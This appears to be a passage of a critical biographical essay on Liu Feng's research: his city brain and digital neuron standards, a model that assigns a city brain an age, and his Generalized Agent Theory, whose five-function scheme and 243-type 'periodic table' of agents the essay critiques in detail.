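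The essay contains hardly any policy proposals. Its most practical advice is that telecom operators should keep upgrading their networks. It ends with six research topics, all of which Liu left open. Some raise political questions that he had not addressed at the round table, including who should own and control the central nervous system, how planners should place sensors without violating privacy, and how much of the information should be public. The list also includes the replacement of workers by connected machines and the dangers those machines might pose.

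The research on cities had begun slightly earlier. In a preprint of 25 October 2017, Liu Ying and Liu Feng complained that after ten years, smart-city projects had vague concepts and no overall design, and that departments did not share data. They proposed a "city cloud brain" and a "city IQ" that would rate a city on its network of connected people and things and on its cloud reflex arcs.

By then Hangzhou had a working City Brain, which was not Liu's. Alibaba Cloud launched it in 2016 to manage traffic, according to *Hangzhou issues first regulatory standard on City Brain system* (2019), a notice on the city government's website. Within two years it had spread to healthcare, tourism, environmental protection and policing, and a version released in September 2018 could cover all 420 square kilometres of the urban area. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, was its architect.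 Neither the notice nor *Jian Wang*, an author biography from Porchlight Books, mentions Liu. The biography describes City Brain as a nonprofit initiative that Wang pioneered and led as a personal effort, while the notice describes it as an Alibaba Cloud product.

Wang's team built a system to run one city's services, while Liu proposed a theory of what all such systems are and how they should connect. Liu's 2008 model of the internet predates Hangzhou's system, but Liu's work on city brains seems to have started about a year after that system.

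Liu, Liu and Zhong (2021), in *Discussion on the Definition and Construction Principles of City Brain*, nevertheless claimed that the internet brain model, combined with smart-city construction, was the root cause of city brains. This may be loosely true, since city brains depend on sensors, cloud computing and networks, but that dependence does not show that their builders used Liu Feng's model.

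### Rules for digital neurons

Liu and colleagues presented the 2021 paper at an engineering conference in Nanchang, and the City Brain Global Standards Research Group publicised it. The paper set out three principles. Builders should use one technical framework for "city neurons" worldwide. People and AI should both be able to control each neuron, with people taking priority. Information routes should follow the city's needs, so that cloud reflex arcs can work.

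In August 2022, the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a learned society, issued a standard for city brains titled *Basic regulations for digital neurons in City Brain*. It names Liu first among several dozen drafters, who also include Shi Yong. More than thirty organisations took part, including China Telecom, Tencent and Baidu.

A digital neuron in this scheme is an online record and control point that represents something in the city: a person, a physical thing or event, a program, or an organisation made up of several of these. Each neuron has a unique identity code, and the coding system has to work across cities and countries that have no authority over one another. Each neuron's settings determine which other neurons may see its information.

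To set up a cloud reflex arc, an administrator states the problem, the arc's importance and how long it should last. The administrator then searches the network for suitable neurons, invites them to join, assigns their roles and sets the route from sensor to decision to action. In Liu's earlier example of an office fire, the administrator would recruit the temperature sensor, the server and the firefighting robot in advance.

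CICC requires every neuron to have a specific human administrator with the highest authority over it. People can switch any AI function on or off, and a human command outranks a conflicting AI command unless otherwise agreed. In 2018 Liu had described human control as a fact about machines, but under CICC engineers have to build it in. The later position is sounder, though the exception for agreements weakens it because the standard does not limit who may agree to give AI priority or for which functions.

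The standard allows one neuron to have complete control over another's functions, and the controlled side then needs the controller's consent to end the arrangement. This control applies only to accounts, but the standard does not exempt accounts that represent people, so a resident's account could in principle be unable to leave. It is unclear how such control fits with the rule that each neuron's own administrator has the highest authority.

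### Institute posts and the age of a city brain

The evidence for Liu's posts in these years comes mainly from the bylines of papers. The 2018 ethics paper still lists Liu at the Academy's centre and its data-mining laboratory. By July 2022 Liu was also affiliated with the Digital Brain Institute of Techxcope (远望智库), a Beijing think tank, and with the Tianfu Institute of International Big Data Strategy and Technology in Chengdu. An author note from the same month calls Liu a professor but does not attach the title to any of the three institutions. The bylines do not show what Liu did at the two newer institutes, or when either post began or ended.

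Both appear, alongside the Academy's centre, on Liu and Liu (2022), *An age assessment model for maturity of city brain development maturity*, which Liu wrote with Liu Ying. It gives a city brain an age, as if it were a growing person. The area under unified planning determines the age band:

| Area covered | Age band |
|---|---|
| Township, district or county | 0–5 |
| City | 6–11 |
| Province | 12–17 |
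| Country | 18–23 |
| World | 24–29 |

Assessors then score six aspects of quality: how well the system solves problems, its digital neurons, cloud reflex arcs, value for money and safety, and how well it works as a whole. They convert the result into years and add them to the band's lower limit.

This gives size far more weight than quality. An excellent city system can score at most 11, while a national system that performs badly on every count still scores at least 18. Planners can therefore raise their score by bringing more territory under one system, whether or not it serves residents better.

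## A general theory of agents and present posts, 2024–2026

Since 2024, following earlier work on city brains, Liu has argued that people, bacteria, computers, atoms and the universe are all agents, and that one model can describe them.

*Generalized Agent Theory from First Principles* (Liu, Lv and Liu, 2025) traces the theory to 2014, when the search for a common measure of human and machine intelligence led to the model of four abilities. The new theory adds control as a fifth. In 2020 the project added two imaginary extremes, an agent with no abilities and an agent with unlimited ones, and two forces that pull everything else towards one or the other.

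### Posts in January 2026

*The Minimal Complete Architecture of Agents* (Liu, Liu and Lv, 2026) lists Liu Feng at two places in Beijing, the Research Center for Network Economy and Knowledge Management at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the "Institute for Digital Brain Research, CST". It doesn't expand "CST" or name his post at either place. In 2022 Liu listed the Digital Brain Institute of the think tank Techxcope, and the "Institute for Digital Brain Research" could be the same institute under a new English name, but that is a guess from the similar names.

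Liu Ying, the co-author from the IQ project, works at the same university's School of Economics and Management. Lv Benfu, the third author, belongs to both the school and the research centre. They have replaced Shi Yong as Liu Feng's regular co-authors.

### From observer to agent

Physicists use "observer" for whoever or whatever takes a measurement. AI researchers use "agent" for a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Feng, Lv and Liu (2024) proposed in *From Observer to Agent* (the preprint server reversed Liu Feng's name) that an observer is one kind of agent. In their view, classical mechanics, relativity and quantum mechanics differ because each assumes an observer with a different level of intelligence. They called the framework "Omega Theory" and illustrated it with an imaginary world, "Experimental Universe 1", where experiments from all three theories run side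 by side. Adjusting the observer's intelligence makes the physics of each theory appear in turn.

In March 2025 the same three went further, proposing in *Agent: A New Paradigm for Fundamental Units of the Universe* that agents are the basic units of nature. Their slogan, "It from Agent", adapts the physicist John Wheeler's "It from Bit", the idea that physical reality arises from information.

The theory defines an agent as any system with five capabilities, but it also counts a rock as an agent whose five capabilities are all zero. By this definition everything is an agent, so calling a rock one adds nothing to what is already known about it.

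The group also argues that the universe as a whole is an agent. It reasons that an all-knowing, all-powerful agent would have to know and control everything, so the universe can be regarded as one great agent. At most, this shows what such an agent would be like if it existed. It gives no reason to think that the universe is one or is becoming one.

### Generalized Agent Theory, June 2025

By June 2025 the framework had its present name. Liu and colleagues derived their five functions from the von Neumann architecture, which has input, output, storage, computation and control. They moved computation into storage, arguing that the result of a calculation already follows from the stored data and rules. They replaced it with creation, which produces something that does not follow from what the system already holds. They gave Newton's discovery of gravitation as one example.

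They measure each function by counting. Input capability, for instance, is the number of distinct elements in the set of signals that an agent can take in:

Cap(In) = |S(In)|

A light sensor that can distinguish 256 levels of brightness would score 256. The count works tolerably for a sensor but badly for control. Control is scored by the number of different commands the agent can issue to its other functions, so a machine with a thousand useless settings would score higher than a pilot with ten good ones.

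Liu and colleagues also defined consciousness as the operation of the control function. They called it self-consciousness if the commands arise inside the agent and other-consciousness if they come from outside. An ordinary computer has finite control in their scheme, so a running computer would seem to be conscious in the second sense. At the 2018 round table, by contrast, Liu saw no scientific path to a conscious robot. The change comes from the definition, not from a discovery about machines, and the definition leaves open whether the machine feels anything.

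### The case for a "theory of everything"

Physicists usually expect a theory of everything to unite the four fundamental forces (gravity, electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces) and to reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. *The Potential of a "Theory of Everything"*, posted in July 2025, adds a third requirement, a single description of physical systems, living things and AI. Generalized Agent Theory fits this requirement better than the other two, as expected, since the theory's proponents added it.

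For the conflict between physical theories, they returned to the observer and treated its intelligence as a dial:

| Observer's level | Physics that would appear |
|---|---|
| No capabilities | No definable laws |
| Finite | Quantum mechanics |
| All-knowing, except for limits such as the speed of light | Relativity |
| All-knowing | Classical mechanics |
| All-knowing and all-powerful | Laws the observer can change at will |

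Quantum mechanics does not fit this appealing picture easily. If quantum uncertainty came only from an observer's limits, a more capable observer could read off the definite values that the first had missed. Experiments on entangled particles have ruled out the simplest account of that kind, in which each particle carries definite values that no distant measurement can affect. Some interpretations keep definite values, but they need extra physics, not just a more capable observer. Relativity raises a similar problem, because fast-moving unstable particles last longer before they decay, and it is hard to see how anyone's lack of information could cause that.

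The paper's hypothesis about the forces is that an "Alpha" field pulls every agent towards zero capability and an "Omega" field pulls it towards unlimited capability. Together they make up one "intelligent field". The four known forces of physics would be forms of this field at different energies and in different situations, and natural selection and the "invisible hand" of the market might be too.

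The paper contains no equation that connects the intelligent field to any of the four forces, and no measurable prediction that could test the connection. Its evidence is indirect and comes from an earlier analysis of how humans, dinosaurs, pandas and sharks evolved. The group acknowledges that the unification is a conjecture that still needs rigorous theory and experiment.

A more basic obstacle, which more work on the same lines would not remove, is that the theory leaves out properties needed to predict physical forces. Its fields act on an agent according to its position in a space of five capabilities, and *The Potential of a "Theory of Everything"* gives quarks, atoms, stars and galaxies a score of zero on all five. An electron and a proton would presumably score zero too. Yet a proton attracts an electron and repels another proton, so the scores cannot predict even the direction of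 the force. The theory would have to add electric charge, which is already part of existing physics.

### The five functions derived again

In the January 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues drop the physics of forces and try to give the five functions a firmer basis. They assume that every agent is an open system that processes information, then ask what can happen to a single piece of information.

Information can enter the system, which is input, or leave it, which is output. Inside, the system either keeps information, which is memory, or loses it. The system also either adds new information, which is generation (formerly called creation), or doesn't. Finally, these four processes run either with regulation, which is control, or without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the five functions are complete and that each is necessary.

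Each of these divisions is exhaustive, but so is any division based on a yes-or-no question, and the derivation does not show that these are the only questions to ask. One could also ask whether the system changes a stored item, or whether a piece of information serves the system's goals. Liu and colleagues would presumably classify the first under memory or generation and the second under control. In that case, the number stays at five because of how they classify functions, and a stricter classification could produce seven. Their own work suggests that the classification is flexible, since they placed computation under storage in June 2025 and under generation seven months later.

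The claim that every function is necessary is also open to doubt. An ant that lays a scent trail and later follows it home uses output and input to do what memory could do. The formal model includes only memory held inside the agent, so the trail doesn't count, but that depends on where one chooses to draw the agent's boundary.

Liu and colleagues concede that their architecture is an axiom. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate and say that completeness follows necessarily once one accepts the premise about information processing. That claim is still too strong, for the reasons above. The comparison is also awkward for them, since mathematicians replaced the parallel postulate and got other geometries that were just as consistent.

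### The 243 types

Each function then gets one of three levels: 0 for none, 1 for finite and 2 for infinite. Five functions with three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, which the paper arranges as a "periodic table" of agents. A type's number comes from reading its levels as digits in base three and adding one:

N = 1 + 81C + 27G + 9M + 3O + I

C is control, G generation, M memory, O output and I input. A thermostat has output and input and, according to Liu and colleagues, nothing else. Its number is therefore 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. Some of their other placings are:

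| No. | C, G, M, O, I | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | An inert gas atom in a vacuum |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | A thermostat |
| 95 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | An arithmetic calculator |
| 119 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | A patient with locked-in syndrome |
| 122 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Bacteria, humans, large language models |
| 237 | 2, 2, 2, 0, 2 | Laplace's demon |
| 243 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | An all-knowing, all-powerful agent |

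Several of these are hard to defend. The thermostat gets a zero for control, although it is a textbook example of a control device and Liu and colleagues themselves describe it as controlling the heating. It also gets a zero for memory, and this conflicts with their own mathematics. In their equations a sensor reading can reach the output only by passing through memory, so a thermostat with no memory could take the temperature but never use the reading. (The equation for output does include the state of the surroundings directly, but if the thermostat relied on that, it would have no use for a sensor.)

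People with locked-in syndrome are almost completely paralysed but can usually still move their eyes or blink. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a book by blinking. Because people with the syndrome can still produce a little output, they belong in type 122 with everyone else.

Under the paper's definitions, a calculator both has generation and lacks it. Liu and colleagues count any process that adds to the stock of information as generation, explicitly including deterministic computation. Yet they also describe a system without generation as a "deterministic mapper", one that always turns the same input into the same output. A calculator that turns 17 + 25 into 42 fits both descriptions. Their own example, a tape recorder, avoids this problem because it only plays back what it has stored. They could fix the definition by saying that a system without generation can only repeat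 things, but they would then have to move the calculator to type 122.

The calculator's present place looks like a leftover from the previous version. In June 2025 an ordinary computer had the same five levels that the calculator has now, because computation was then part of storage. The 2026 paper moves computers to type 122 but doesn't move the calculator. Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the state of every particle and can calculate the whole past and future, has moved further. In June 2025 it was an example of the all-powerful agent, number 243. In July it had infinite input and storage and nothing else, which would make it number 21. The new role of computation explains why the demon later needed generation, but not why its control went from zero to infinite.

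Even with those placings corrected, the table gives little information about real things. Only 31 types have some ability but no infinite ability, and a single type includes every living organism on Earth, along with computers, robots and the observers of quantum mechanics. Of the 210 types that mix infinite levels with lower ones, Liu and colleagues match two to observers in physics and suggest that the other 208 may be by-products of the mathematics. They compare the gaps to those in Mendeleev's table of the elements, but Mendeleev predicted the properties of missing elements closely enough for chemists to recognise them. An empty cell in Liu's table shows only that a combination of levels is mathematically possible.

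Liu's views have changed since 2018, when he and Shi wrote that AI could not replace people in creativity. Liu and colleagues now say that language models have the same five functions as humans and, in some fields, approach or exceed people in memory and in generating reasoning. The change comes partly from a looser definition of generation, which no longer has to be original. They now say the main difference between people and models is control, because people set their own goals while designers and users set a model's. They leave open whether a program that breaks a task into steps and carries them out has goals of its own.

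### What "alignment" means in the scheme

To show how widely the five functions apply, Liu and colleagues describe 19 concepts as combinations of them. For example, memorising a poem needs only input and memory, while learning to ride a bicycle needs all five, because the learner has to act, see the result and correct the error.

Liu and colleagues use "alignment", one of the 19, to mean putting different kinds of data into a shared space of meanings, so that a picture of a dog and the word "dog" end up close together. This is narrower and more technical than the usual sense in AI safety, which is making a system's goals and behaviour match what people want. Their formula for alignment is C∘(M + G), control acting on memory and generation, which is also their formula for computation, reasoning, abstraction and planning. Liu and colleagues reply that subdividing the functions, for instance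 splitting memory into short-term and long-term, can distinguish the five, but then most of the explanation comes from the subdivisions.

The safety problem is closer to what Liu and colleagues call command, in which agent A sends an instruction and agent B receives, stores and carries it out. They describe B's action as essentially an extension of A's intention, which assumes that B understands the instruction perfectly and obeys it. Their formula has no term for an AI system that misreads the instruction, follows its wording but misses its purpose, or pursues something else. They do not discuss AI risk in the paper, although they hope to use the five functions to judge how close a system is to artificial general intelligence.

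### Publication and response

The theory has been published at least once. *Agent: Redefining the Fundamental Units of Universe* (Liu, Lv and Liu, 2025) sets out the argument about the universe in ten pages, in the proceedings of a swarm intelligence conference held in Yokohama in July 2025. The proceedings belong to a long-running Springer series in computer science, so physicists may not have examined the physics closely.

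The other five papers discussed here are preprints, which the server labels as not peer-reviewed. No journal seems to have published any of them, and no physicists or AI researchers outside the group seem to have published a response. The 2026 paper ends with plans for experiments, including tests of its predictions against data from biological evolution and AI training. No results from these experiments seem to have appeared by December 2026, nor any later paper in the series.
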